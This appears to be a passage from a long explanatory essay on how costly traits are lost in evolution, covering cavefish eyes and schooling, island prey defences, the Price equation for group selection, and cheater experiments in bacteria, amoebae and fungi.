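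Some broken genes affect sight. When Roback and colleagues disrupted the gene *pde6c* in surface fish, the fish had smaller eyes and often failed to follow moving stripes. Another gene, *lrit1a*, helps mice distinguish visual signals in daylight. Most Pachón fish have a broken version, and the surrounding DNA shows no sign of selection, as expected if the gene had simply become useless. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* found more broken vision genes than expected among 512 genes damaged only in cavefish. Either relaxed selection or selection for blindness would produce that excess.

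Researchers look for selection mainly by finding selective sweeps, the uniform stretches of DNA that a favoured variant leaves as it spreads. Moran and colleagues found signs of sweeps in 21 per cent of the genome in cave populations and 14 per cent in surface populations. Regions linked to eye size held 26 per cent of the genes with sweeps only in caves, compared with 23 per cent of all genes. The difference is statistically significant but small.

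Swept variants in genes related to cave traits arose about 150,000 to 190,000 years ago, close to when the fish entered the caves. This was true for both lost and improved traits. This timing fits rapid adaptation better than gradual decay, although the dating covers only variants that already showed signs of selection.

*A pangenome framework uncovers the role of deletions in repeated evolution* (2026) adds evidence from large deletions (at least 50 DNA letters). It identified 2,431 that were common in at least one cave and absent from all sampled surface fish. In 67 genes, the two cave lineages had lost different stretches of the same gene. Of these genes, 99 per cent had a sweep in a population with the deletion, compared with 8 to 15 per cent of genes without large insertions or deletions. The study concludes that repeated selection, not drift, probably made these deletions common.

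Gene length could explain much of this contrast. A gene counted as swept if any 5,000-letter window in it had the signature, so long genes had more chances to qualify. The 67 genes have a median length of about 231,000 letters, three times that of the other genes with cave-specific deletions. Of those other genes, 62 per cent had sweeps. If a gene three times as long has three independent chances at that rate, about 95 per cent of the 67 would qualify without any special selection on them. According to the study, finding a deletion and a sweep in the same gene does not prove selection for the deletion. Only 14 of the 2,431 deletions lay in exons, the parts of genes that end up in the finished RNA message.

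Recent work on other cavefish has not settled the balance between drift and selection. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches* found reduced activity in vision genes of a blind Chinese loach and attributed it partly to neutral mutation. Yale University's *Dark ages* (2025) reports that different species of amblyopsid cavefish in the eastern United States colonised caves and lost their eyes independently. This repetition confirms that life in darkness reliably leads to eye loss, but it does not show whether drift or selection is responsible.

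### How cavefish stopped schooling

Fish in a school swim close together and in the same direction, which can protect them from predators and help them find food. In *Loss of Schooling Behavior in Cavefish through Sight-Dependent and Sight-Independent Mechanisms*, Kowalko, Rohner and colleagues (2013) suggested several reasons why cavefish stopped schooling. Caves seem to have no large predators, and when food is scarce, fish that stay close together compete for it. Schooling may also have disappeared because the fish went blind, or as a side effect of other changes in their senses or brains.

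Kowalko and colleagues moved a school of plastic fish through a tank and recorded how long a live fish followed it. Surface fish followed the school even if they had grown up alone, so they had not learned the behaviour from others. Fish from three caves did not follow it. Groups of cavefish also swam farther apart than groups of surface fish.

Surface fish stopped following the models in the dark, possibly only because they had learned to rely on sight. To test this, Kowalko and colleagues removed the lenses from surface larvae, which makes the eyes degenerate much as they do in cavefish. Fish that had lost both lenses did not school as adults, while those that had lost one followed the models normally but stayed farther apart from one another.

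The first tetras to enter a dark cave must therefore have stopped schooling at once, before any of their genes had changed. From then on, selection could not maintain genes that were useful only for schooling, whether or not there were predators.

Cavefish also have more sensors for water movement on their heads, which could make close neighbours unpleasant, but this seems to explain little of their loss of schooling. When Kowalko and colleagues disabled the sensors with an antibiotic, neither cavefish nor surface fish changed their spacing significantly. Among hybrids of the two, fish with more sensors schooled only slightly less.

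To look for causes other than blindness, the researchers bred second-generation hybrids, nearly all of which had eyes. Hybrids with larger eyes tended to school more, but the correlation was weak (0.27, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then singled out 151 hybrids that could evidently see, since these fish preferred the dark part of a tank. Their schooling still ranged from strong to none, so blindness could not explain all the variation. However, the test was crude, since a fish might see well enough to avoid light but not to follow another fish.

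*Social-like responses are inducible in asocial Mexican cavefish* reports a QTL that affected schooling among the sighted hybrids. Unexpectedly, fish with two cave variants at that locus schooled more. The cave variant might increase appetite and lead fish to pursue the plastic models as food. The QTL is evidence of a genetic influence on schooling that is independent of sight, but it cannot explain why cavefish lost the behaviour.

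In *Kinematic analysis of social interactions deconstructs the evolved loss of schooling behavior* (2022), Patch, Paz and colleagues measured the distances and angles between live fish instead of using plastic models. Surface fish swam close together and in line, while Pachón cavefish did neither. If blindness were the main cause, surface fish deprived of sight should have arranged themselves as cavefish do. Patch and colleagues concluded that the loss depends only partly on vision and may be an adaptation that changes how cavefish explore their surroundings. The adaptation remains a hypothesis because they did not measure whether solitary cavefish leave more offspring.

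Cavefish have also become less aggressive. *Convergence on reduced aggression through shared behavioral traits in multiple populations* found that surface fish remain aggressive in the dark, so blindness alone does not explain this change either. Since cavefish have both lost their schooling and become less aggressive, they may have become less responsive to other fish in general, rather than specifically less cooperative.

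### What the textbook example supports

Cave animals have lost eyes and pigment in hundreds and probably thousands of lineages, according to *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*. This is strong evidence that complex traits often disappear once they stop being useful, but much weaker evidence that random mutation alone removes them. In the Mexican tetra, selection, direct or indirect, probably caused much of the loss, because the cave populations are young and sighted fish keep arriving.

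Schooling is an even less suitable model for the decay of cooperation. A fish in a school gains protection for itself, and none of the proposed explanations involves cheaters that exploited the rest. In the dark caves, fish also lost the means to school at the same time as they lost much of the reason to do so. To separate the effects of these two losses, biologists need animals that can still see and move normally but no longer face their predators.

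## Why some defences of island prey vanish quickly and others persist

Remote islands often have no mammalian predators, and travellers since Darwin have noticed that the birds and reptiles there let people walk right up to them. Biologists call this island tameness. The usual explanation is that defences have drawbacks even when nothing attacks. An animal that keeps looking up eats less, and one that runs from harmless visitors wastes energy, so less wary animals should leave more offspring where there are no predators.

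Prey lose their defences at very different speeds. Northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, lost their aversion to the smell of cats and dingoes within 13 generations on an Australian island. Some Californian ground squirrels still throw sand at rattlesnakes after an estimated 70,000 years without them.

An animal may be tame because it inherited tameness, which is an evolutionary loss, or because it never had reason to learn fear. Lack of experience can make animals tame within a single generation, but wariness can return just as fast when predators do. Tameness is therefore evidence of evolutionary loss only to the extent that researchers have ruled out inexperience.

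### Tame lizards and fearless quolls

Biologists usually measure tameness by flight initiation distance, which is how close a threat gets before the animal flees. In *Island tameness*, Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014) compiled published distances for 66 lizard species, 25 of them from islands. They used only trials in which a researcher walked steadily towards the lizard, and left out populations accustomed to people. They also adjusted for body size and walking speed, because large lizards and those facing a faster approach flee sooner.

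Island lizards let people come closer before fleeing than mainland lizards did, and species on more distant islands let them come closer still. Among the island species, distance from the mainland, body size and the person's walking speed together accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in flight distance. Close relatives didn't have especially similar flight distances once these factors were taken into account, so the pattern is unlikely to have arisen because a few naturally tame families happened to colonise the islands.

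The comparison cannot show whether the tameness is inherited, since the lizards were wild animals with different experiences. Cooper and colleagues also did not count predators. They assumed that remote islands have fewer, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence that reduced predation caused the tameness. However, they cite a lizard population whose flight distance fell within 30 years of its introduction to an island with fewer predators.

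Some island animals are warier than their mainland relatives, so living on an island is evidently a poor substitute for a direct measure of danger. When researchers tried to catch lizards for *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, 58.2 per cent of those on seven islands escaped, compared with 14.4 per cent of those on the neighbouring peninsula. The paper's subtitle raises the possibility that scientists had collected too many specimens, in which case the collectors had acted as predators. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes an island population of rattlesnakes that is also unusually defensive.

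The quoll study separated inheritance from experience much better. *The perils of paradise* (Jolly, Webb and Phillips, 2018) compared mainland quolls with the descendants of quolls that conservationists had moved to an island without predators. The animals had to put their snouts through a hole in a box to reach food, and some holes were lined with cat or dingo fur. Mainland quolls and their captive-born young avoided the predators' scent, but island quolls did not.

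If quolls had to learn this fear from encounters with predators, the captive-born mainland young should have been as indifferent as the island animals. The difference is therefore probably genetic, although mothers might have passed on some wariness in other ways.

Jolly and colleagues point out that conservationists had generally assumed such losses would be slow. Thirteen generations are far too few for random new mutations to have destroyed the response. Selection for variants already present could have done so, but it would have had to be very strong. In a simple model with two competing types, fearless animals that start at 10 per cent of the population need to leave about 40 per cent more offspring per generation than wary ones to reach 90 per cent in 13 generations. If they start at half, they need to leave about 18 per cent more.

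Quolls may have lost their fear more easily if the founders happened to include many fearless animals. Research on livestock has also linked a fearful temperament genetically to lower fertility, so nervous quolls may have had fewer young as well as less time to feed.

### Safety in numbers

Many animals look up less and feed more when others of their kind are nearby, which biologists call a group-size effect. It makes sense as a defence because a predator can take only one victim at a time and neighbours may also spot the danger. Competition can produce a similar pattern, since animals in a crowd may eat faster to get their share. The first few companions should add more safety than later ones, whereas the effect of competition may increase in a straight line with group size.

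Blumstein (2002), in *Moving to suburbia*, reviewed work on tammar wallabies, cat-sized relatives of kangaroos, at four sites with different predators.

| Site | Predators that remain | Time without mammalian predators | Group-size effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutanning, Australian mainland | Mammals, birds and reptiles | None | Yes |
| Garden Island | Pythons and occasional eagles | About 7,000 years | Yes |
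| Kangaroo Island | Eagles | About 9,500 years | Yes |
| Rotorua, New Zealand | None of importance, apart from recent hunting by people | About 130 years | No |

Only one wallaby population lost the effect. Of the island populations, it had spent the least time away from mammalian predators, but it was also the only one with no other natural predator. Blumstein, Daniel and Springett (2004), in *A Test of the Multi‐Predator Hypothesis*, concluded that complete isolation from predators had led to a rapid loss. However, there was only one such population, and wallabies were fairly scarce where the researchers watched them, which could have hidden an effect.

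On Kangaroo Island, wedge-tailed eagles can kill a tammar wallaby, but an adult western grey kangaroo is too big for them. Blumstein and Daniel (2002), in *Isolation from mammalian predators differentially affects two congeners*, analysed 243 observations of wallabies and 155 of kangaroos from the island and from Tutanning. Wallabies adjusted their vigilance to group size at both sites, but kangaroos did so only at Tutanning.

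The wallabies fed mainly after dark, when eagles don't hunt. A daytime predator may therefore have preserved a defence that the animals also use at night, when they have little need of it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just one site of each kind and the vegetation differed between them. Kangaroos were observed only 53 times on the island, about half as often as at Tutanning, so a weak effect would have been harder to detect there. Wallabies may also gather for other reasons, such as friendly contact with relatives.

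*Foraging behavior of three Tasmanian macropodid marsupials* (Blumstein and Daniel, 2003) compared kangaroos and wallabies at a site with predators to those on a predator-free island, where people had moved them about 30 years earlier. The island animals let humans come closer. Neither site showed a group-size effect, so the comparison cannot show whether island life removed one.

None of this work directly tested whether group-size effects are inherited. Blumstein considers them relatively hard-wired in tammars because they occur at three of the four sites, but wallabies at those three sites all had predators to learn from. The researchers also measured only whether wallabies in groups behave as if they were safer, not whether they survive better.

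Tests of predator recognition come closer to separating inheritance from experience. Captive wallabies from Kangaroo Island had presumably never met a fox or cat in the wild, yet they became more vigilant and thumped their feet when they saw a model of one. New Zealand wallabies responded only to the largest model, a thylacine, which is an extinct marsupial predator. Neither group had lived with foxes or cats, so experience with those animals can't explain the difference, although the Kangaroo Island wallabies might have learned a more general wariness from living with eagles.

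Neither group of tammar wallabies reacted to the sounds of predators, and wallabies without experience of predators did not avoid their smell. Tammars apparently inherit the ability to recognise predators by sight but have to learn to recognise their sounds and smells. Even closely related defences in one species can therefore disappear at very different speeds.

Other island animals also seem to rely less on groups. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island behaviour, includes a comparison in which 46 bird species flocked less on islands. It also shows how often researchers don't know whether such changes are learned or inherited.

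Guppies in Trinidad offer the best chance to watch a group defence change. Waterfalls keep large predatory fish out of the upper streams, so one river can contain guppies under both high and low predation. *Using activity and sociability to characterize collective motion* compared groups of eight females from four high-predation and four low-predation sites. Groups from high-predation sites were more sociable and less active, though the difference in sociability was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

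Those fish grew up in the wild, so they may have learned to stay together. *How predation shapes the social interaction rules of shoaling fish* also used wild adults, and it notes that the sites can also differ in water depth, light and tree cover. According to Lahti and colleagues, experiments with laboratory-reared guppies showed that some defences differed between populations largely because of experience.

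Transplant experiments remove much of the doubt about where a population started. In *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) describe an experiment in which researchers moved guppies from a dangerous stretch of river to a safer one. Sixteen years and about 50 generations later, the males were more colourful and the females' pattern of reproduction had changed, but laboratory tests found no decline in schooling. In another transplanted population, defensive behaviour did decline after about 100 generations.

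The delay is puzzling because staying close together seems to make fish less able to defend a patch of food. One possible reason is that the safer streams still contain a predator, *Rivulus hartii*, which biologists don't regard as a major threat to adult guppies but which could still make schooling worthwhile. The transplanted guppies could also still see one another, unlike cavefish, which stopped schooling at once in the dark.

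### Defences that outlast the predator

Californian ground squirrels have kept much of their behaviour towards snakes. Lahti and colleagues describe squirrels around Lake Tahoe that live without snakes but still recognise them as predators, although their resistance to rattlesnake venom has almost disappeared. Other populations have retained some of the behaviour for up to 300,000 years. Blumstein reports that squirrels that have never met a snake show it, so they must inherit it. Arctic ground squirrels, however, have lived without snakes for about three million years and have neither the venom resistance nor any apparent recognition of snakes.

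Rayner and colleagues found many other cases in which behaviour outlasted anatomy or physiology. Village weavers, for example, are African birds that reject the eggs cuckoos lay in their nests. People took some to Hispaniola and Mauritius, which had no such cuckoos. The birds kept the tendency to reject strange eggs for at least 100 to 200 years, but their own eggs became less distinctive, which made foreign eggs harder to recognise.

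Baltic clams still burrow away from crabs after several thousand years without them. Impala, wildebeest and warthogs responded to recorded lion calls much as animals living with lions did, even after up to about 20 generations without lions. The University of Cambridge reported that several generations after people had eradicated introduced predators, small ground finches in the Galápagos still fled early, losing time for feeding and breeding.

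These examples show that persistence is common enough to need explaining, but not how often behaviour outlasts anatomy, because Rayner and colleagues collected published cases and nobody had yet tested the pattern quantitatively. Observers may also notice a shrunken organ more easily than a weakened behaviour.

A biologist studying threespine sticklebacks could easily mistake an old weakness for the loss of a defence. These small fish colonised many Alaskan lakes from the sea. Some of the lakes contain native trout or their relatives. Others had no large predatory fish for thousands of generations, though people have recently introduced trout to some of them. In *The evolution of antipredator behaviour following relaxed and reversed selection*, Wund, Baker and colleagues (2015) simulated attacks by trout and birds on fish from three populations in each of the three kinds of lake (native trout,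 no trout and introduced trout) and from three oceanic populations.

Sticklebacks living with trout responded more strongly to the simulated trout than oceanic sticklebacks, which represent the ancestors, even where trout had arrived only within the past few decades. Fish from trout-free lakes responded about as weakly as the oceanic fish, so they had not lost a stronger ancestral response. Comparisons between wild-caught and laboratory-reared fish indicated that both genes and learning contributed to the differences.

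A new predator does not always have such an effect. Johnson, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Predator Experience Shapes Behaviour*, compared stone wētā, large New Zealand insects, on two islands. Conservationists had brought weka, large flightless birds, to one island in 2004, but wētā from the two islands did not differ in how much they sought refuge or moved around in the open.

### What sets the speed

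The burden a defence places on an animal is probably the largest influence on how fast the defence disappears. Sticklebacks, for example, grow more slowly when they develop bony armour plates in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water supplies fewer of the minerals they need. Many lake populations have lost much of their armour but kept their behavioural defences.

The loss of a defence is unusually well dated in Lake Constance, in central Europe. From the 1950s to about 1980, nutrient pollution fed growing numbers of toxic cyanobacteria, and the water flea *Daphnia galeata* evolved resistance to them. The cyanobacteria then became scarce as the lake recovered. Water fleas leave dormant eggs in the mud, which builds up in datable layers. For *Reversed evolution of grazer resistance to cyanobacteria* (2021), Isanta-Navarro, Hairston and colleagues hatched eggs from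 different decades and reared the animals under the same conditions, so differences between the decades had to be inherited.

Each genetic line received either green algae alone or a mixture with 20 per cent toxic cyanobacteria. The toxic food slowed growth more in all nine lines from the 2000s than in any of the eight from the 1980s, and lines from the 1990s were in between. Five of the eight older lines produced three broods of live young on the toxic mixture, but none of the recent lines reproduced, so the population had lost the ability to reproduce on this food in about two decades.

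Isanta-Navarro and colleagues attribute the loss of resistance to selection against it, because random change should be much slower. However, they could not find the disadvantage of being resistant, as populations of resistant and vulnerable water fleas grew equally well on good food. They suggest that resistance may be a disadvantage only under some other stress, such as the sparse, phosphorus-poor food of the cleaner lake. It is also unclear whether the vulnerable animals survived in small numbers throughout, hatched from eggs in older mud or arrived from nearby lakes. A large enough influx would reduce the advantage they needed to take over.

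How often an animal uses a defence also matters. A constant defence has a constant cost, but a response that needs a trigger costs little while nothing triggers it. The average disadvantage of the trait is roughly

s = m + f × c,

where m is the cost of maintaining the ability, f is the average number of times something triggers it in a lifetime, and c is the cost each time. Suppose that maintenance is free and each false alarm costs 1 per cent of an animal's offspring. If every animal has one false alarm in its life, s is 1 per cent, and selection would remove the response from a population of 100,000 within about 2,800 generations, as calculated earlier for a trait with that cost.

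If only one animal in 2,000 ever has a false alarm, s falls to 0.0005 per cent. That is half of 1/N, so selection has little effect. With a mutation rate of one in a million, a broken variant that will spread then takes an average of about 632,000 generations to appear. This may be why squirrels lost their venom resistance long before they lost their behaviour towards snakes. The same arithmetic applies to policing that is rarely needed, although any machinery that runs all the time adds to m.

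A defence may also survive because the animal needs the same machinery for something else. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy (pleiotropy is the influence of one gene on several traits). Field crickets in Hawaii are a likely example. A parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song, and several mutations that silence males by changing their wings have spread. The silent males still make the movements of singing, which use energy, and some populations showed no drop in effort after about 50 generations. The nerve circuits that drive these movements are also involved in other behaviour, so a mutation that disabled them would probably do wider harm.

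Links between traits can even strengthen a defence after its target has gone. In a field experiment in Trinidad, biologists moved guppies to streams without *Gyrodactylus*, a harmful external parasite. After four and eight generations, females were more resistant than the ancestral population, although the biologists had expected resistance to decline. They ruled out differences in body size and death rate as explanations. They also found no decline in the fish's tolerance of parasites, a change that might have raised resistance indirectly.

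The result is therefore credible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of losing a parasite, because the new streams also lacked the guppies' major predators. Guppies likely to be eaten young gain little from a strong defence against parasites, while those that may live long gain more. The researchers think selection for longer life probably also increased resistance.

Blumstein's multi-predator hypothesis holds that an animal's defences against different predators are so closely linked that one remaining predator can preserve many of them, while the loss of every predator allows rapid decay. The New Zealand wallabies fit this prediction, as do the lizards in *What Need for Speed?*, which sprinted slowest on islands with no predators and at intermediate speeds where any type of predator remained. Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss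 of anti‐predator traits*, compared woylies, small Australian marsupials, in one reserve without mammalian predators and another with a native mammalian predator. They concluded that a low level of predation may keep defences from disappearing, but a comparison of two reserves can't rule out other local causes.

Sticklebacks are a harder case for the hypothesis. Birds hunted them in all the lakes, but fish from lakes without trout responded less to trout than fish from lakes with trout. Wund and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that birds had maintained the response. However, oceanic sticklebacks were no more responsive than those from trout-free lakes, so it is unclear how much of a response there was to maintain. A remaining predator may preserve defences only against predators that attack in a similar way.

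A rival explanation is that very intense past predation can leave defences that persist as long as they reduce fitness only slightly. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* considers both this explanation and the multi-predator hypothesis for two island pitvipers whose ancestors lost contact with the mainland 11,000 years ago. Both can explain why a defence survives when some predators remain, but they differ more clearly when all predators disappear. The wallabies lost the group-size effect within 130 years without predators, although their ancestors had faced many. This favours the multi-predator hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only one population.

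If every member of a population has the same working genes for a defence, selection cannot remove it until a mutation arises, however much the defence reduces survival or reproduction. Père David's deer, which descend from 18 captive animals, have kept grooming patterns suited to removing ticks through about 800 years of captivity with few or no ticks. Rayner and colleagues suggest that a lack of genetic variation may have slowed the loss of this grooming.

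Migration can maintain a defence that is no longer useful if newcomers keep arriving from places where it still is, as surface fish bring working eye genes into caves. It can also speed up the loss if the newcomers lack the defence, as probably happened in the worms that lost their cadmium resistance. Lahti and colleagues caution that no natural case provides definitive evidence that gene flow, low cost or a shortage of variation has kept a useless trait in existence.

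### When to expect a loss

The island evidence concerns animals that mostly protect themselves, so it says little about cheaters. The conditions for losing a defence do not depend on predators, however, and they can be applied to any inherited costly trait. Selection should remove one quickly if all of the following hold:

1. The trait has lost every use that repaid its cost, including rare uses and protection against threats that remain.
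2. It is still costly on average, either because it runs all the time or because something keeps triggering it, and this cost is large compared with 1/N.
3. A change can remove the trait or make it cheaper without damaging something else that matters.
4. Carriers of such a change already exist or soon arise, pass it on, and compete with those that keep the trait.
5. Newcomers do not restore the trait faster than selection removes it.

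If a trait is useless but barely reduces fitness, only random mutations can erode it, and they do so slowly. A trait that each generation has to learn can disappear without any of these conditions, as soon as one generation grows up without the experience that teaches it.

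## What happens to cooperation when competition between groups weakens

An island animal that loses a useless defence gains by saving the resources the defence used, but a member of a cooperative group can gain by losing a trait that is still useful, because the other members go on providing the benefit. Such cheaters can therefore spread while every member still needs cooperation, and the whole group does worse as they become common.

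### The Price equation for two levels

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates selection within groups from selection between them. Suppose a population consists of groups of equal size, and p is the share of cooperators in the whole population. In one generation, p changes by

Δp = Cov(Wⱼ, pⱼ) / W̄ + Ave(Wⱼ × Δpⱼ) / W̄.

For group j, pⱼ is the initial share of cooperators, Δpⱼ is the change in that share within the group, and Wⱼ is the group's output, the average number of offspring per member. W̄ is the average output of all the groups.

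The between-group term is Cov(Wⱼ, pⱼ) / W̄, where Cov is the covariance, the average over all groups of (Wⱼ − W̄) × (pⱼ − p). The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to produce more offspring.

The within-group term, Ave(Wⱼ × Δpⱼ) / W̄, averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups with higher output. It is negative if cheaters outbreed the cooperators around them.

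Price applied the equation to groups that exchange no migrants, and Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, extended it to groups that do. Wade also points out that the equation describes selection but not necessarily its lasting effect, which depends on how offspring inherit the trait. In the calculations below, offspring are always the same type as their parent.

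Take two equal groups, one with 80 per cent cooperators and the other with 20 per cent. A cooperator leaves 10 per cent fewer offspring than a cheater in the same group. After one generation, the cooperators' share of the first group is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2) = 78.3 per cent,

and by the same calculation their share of the second group is 18.4 per cent.

Suppose a group's output is proportional to 1 + kp, where p is its starting share of cooperators and k measures how strongly output depends on cooperation. If k is 1, the outputs are in the ratio 1.8 to 1.2, so the first group supplies 60 per cent of the next generation. The overall share of cooperators is then 0.6 × 78.3 + 0.4 × 18.4, or about 54.3 per cent.

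| k | Between-group term (percentage points) | Within-group term (percentage points) | Overall share after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.7 | 48.3 per cent |
| 0.21 | +1.7 | −1.7 | 50.0 per cent |
| 1 | +6.0 | −1.7 | 54.3 per cent |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups whatever the value of k. Their overall share still rises if k is above about 0.21, because the more cooperative group then makes up enough of the next generation to outweigh the declines within each group.

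If there is only one group, its output is the average output and its share of cooperators is the overall share. Wⱼ − W̄ and pⱼ − p are therefore both zero, and so is the between-group term. A group full of cooperators might be twice as productive as a group full of cheaters, but without a second group this difference has no effect on which type spreads.

Only the within-group term remains, and in this example it cuts the ratio of cooperators to cheaters by 10 per cent per generation. Cooperators fall from half of the group to 1 per cent in about 44 generations. The descendants of a single cheater in a group of 100,000 would make up half of the group after about 110 generations, if its line survived the first few. By comparison, at the mutation rate used earlier, a neutral mutation that disables a trait in a population of that size takes a million generations on average just to appear and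 start spreading.

The within-group term can also be zero. If all members of a group are the same type, selection within the group has no differences to act on. If cheaters' offspring are no more likely to cheat than anyone else's, having more of them doesn't make cheating more common in the next generation. Cheaters can therefore take over only where the members of a group differ and pass on their differences, which would also be true of sub-agents inside an AI.

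### Groups that compete less or differ less

A population can have many groups and still have no selection between them. If a fish farmer restocks a hundred tanks every year by taking the same number of young fish from each, a tank that is much more cooperative and productive still contributes no more than the others. Biologists call this soft selection, and Wade shows that it makes the between-group term zero by assumption, which has the same effect as setting k to zero. Under hard selection, the farmer would take fish in proportion to each tank's output, so cooperative tanks could contribute more.

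The between-group term also shrinks if the groups become more alike. In the example with 80 and 20 per cent cooperators, 36 per cent of the variation in the population lies between the groups. This proportion is one measure of relatedness, which is how much more similar group members are to one another than to the population as a whole. If one group were all cooperators and the other all cheaters, relatedness would be 1 and no cheater would have a cooperator in its group to exploit.

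If the groups have 60 and 40 per cent cooperators, relatedness is only 0.04 and no value of k can stop cooperation from declining. Even if output were proportional to the share of cooperators, the between-group term would add only 2 percentage points, less than the roughly 2.5 that the within-group term would subtract.

Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, modeled a gene variant that makes its carriers compete harder with their siblings but reduces the family's output. In their model, selection between families against this variant is exactly half as strong when the young are half siblings as when they are full siblings.

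Cooperation also depends on renewing the differences between groups. Suppose k is 1 and the groups with 80 and 20 per cent cooperators never mix. The more cooperative group soon makes up most of the population, and the overall share of cooperators rises to about 64 per cent after five generations. But cheaters keep gaining inside that group too, and by the fourteenth generation cooperators are in the minority. Starting each new group from a single cell can prevent this, because the group then begins with only one type.

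At least three changes can therefore undermine cooperation:

- The members may no longer need what cooperation provides.
- Relatedness may fall, so that cheaters find more cooperators to exploit.
- Competition between groups may weaken, so that cooperative groups gain less from their higher output.

All three can count as relaxed selection, but their effects may differ. Experiments with microbes have tested each, though some changed more than one at once.

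### Bacteria that no longer needed to cooperate

*Myxococcus xanthus* is an unusually social bacterium. Its cells glide over surfaces together, and when food runs out they gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, in which some become hardy spores. Velicer, Kroos and Lenski (1998) tested what happens to these behaviours when cells have no use for them. According to *MyxoEE-1*, the experiment's project page, they grew 12 populations for 1,000 generations in shaken broth with plenty of food. They moved 1 per cent of each population to fresh broth each day, so the experiment took about 150 days.

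The populations systematically lost their ability to glide, form fruiting bodies and make spores, although the details differed among them. The experimenters had relaxed the need for these traits. The cells did not starve, so they did not build fruiting bodies, and a mutant that could no longer help build one had no other cells' help to exploit.

The losses are therefore more like those in the yeast that stopped responding to mating signals than like a takeover by cheaters. Random damage alone was probably too slow to explain them. At the mutation rate given earlier for the sporulation genes of *Bacillus subtilis*, only about 7 per cent of cells would have lost sporulation after 1,000 generations, even if every mutation destroyed it. *Myxococcus* may have a larger set of vulnerable genes, but selection for faster growth is more likely to be the main cause.

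Some of the evolved bacteria turned out to be cheaters, producing more than their share of the spores when experimenters starved them together with cooperative cells. Selection had not favoured them for cheating, because they had evolved where there was no fruiting body to exploit. Disuse can therefore produce cheaters as a by-product, and they do harm only when the group needs cooperation again.

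### Amoebae mixed with strangers

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. Starving amoebae gather and form a fruiting body, in which about 20 per cent of the cells die to make a stalk. The other 80 per cent become spores on top of the stalk, where they are more likely to disperse. A cheater is an amoeba whose descendants make up more than their fair share of the spores.

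Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) lowered relatedness among amoebae that still had to cooperate. They started 24 lines from a single clone and put each through 31 rounds of growth and starvation, or about 290 generations. At the start of each round they spread a million thoroughly mixed spores on a plate, so a new cheater's neighbours were mostly cooperators rather than its own relatives.

Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* that 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor by the end of the experiment. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in one line 69 per cent could not. The researchers tested a few of these clones, and most were cheaters. The larger their share in a mixture with the ancestor, the fewer spores the mixture produced.

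Random mutation cannot explain these numbers. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept 90 lines of amoebae for almost a thousand generations, repeatedly restarting each line from one randomly chosen amoeba to remove nearly all selection. *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that none of the lines lost the ability to form fruiting bodies. Since there were roughly 100,000 opportunities for a loss, the rate of loss is very probably below 3 in 100,000 per generation. At that rate, fewer than 1 per cent of clones would be unable to fruit after 290 generations.

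Selection must therefore have favoured the clones that could not fruit, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as being better at catching bacteria. Walker and colleagues examined lines from another experiment in which researchers had also mixed the amoebae thoroughly, but moved them to fresh food every 48 hours, before they could form fruiting bodies. After 30 rounds, or roughly 230 generations, all 2,060 clones checked from these lines and their ancestors could still form fruiting bodies, although about 3 per cent formed misshapen ones.

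Amoebae that formed fruiting bodies in every round lost the ability much faster than amoebae that never formed them. If disuse were the cause, we would expect the opposite. The result makes sense only if the mutants benefited from something in the social stage, and cheating is the obvious candidate. The comparison isn't perfect, because the lines that never fruited came from three wild strains and the others from a laboratory strain.

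The mutations also indicate selection. Walker and colleagues sequenced the 24 lines and found 15 different mutations in one gene, *grlG*, spread across 14 of the lines. None were silent. Mutations in the first half of the gene were strongly associated with the loss of fruiting. In the three lines tested for this, 55 of 62 clones that could not fruit had such a mutation, compared with one of 27 that could. Mutations in the second half also spread, but were about as common in clones that could fruit (34 of 39) as in clones that could not (37 of 39). They may have allowed amoebae to cheat in mixed groups while still being able to fruit on their own, but the researchers have not tested this.

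However, cheating does not always explain the effects of lower relatedness. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of the same amoeba and followed 12 populations at each level of relatedness for ten social generations. One strain won in all 12 populations at high relatedness, while three strains predominated in all 12 at low relatedness. Differences in cheating between the strains did not account for this result. The experiment tested existing strains, whereas the 24 laboratory lines had time to produce new mutants.

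### One shared colony or millions of separate ones

The experiment by Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues had no matching lines at high relatedness. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) compared high and low relatedness in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. Its spores grow into filaments that fuse into one network, and nuclei, which carry the cell's DNA, can move through parts of it. A nucleus can cheat by getting into more of the spores while contributing less to the network's growth.

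The researchers grew eight lines of an ordinary strain and eight of a mutant that cannot fuse. Twice a week they moved 1 per cent of each line's spores to a fresh tube, for 31 transfers, or about 205 generations. Each tube began with around two million spores. The ordinary spores fused into a single colony, while each mutant spore grew into its own colony.

Spore production fell in all eight lines that could fuse, to an average of a third of its original level, but did not change significantly in the lines that could not. All eight fusing lines contained types that made far fewer spores when grown alone, with a reduction of about 64-fold in one type. Most of these types still increased relative to the ancestor when they started as 10 per cent of a mixture, largely because they reduced the ancestor's spore production.

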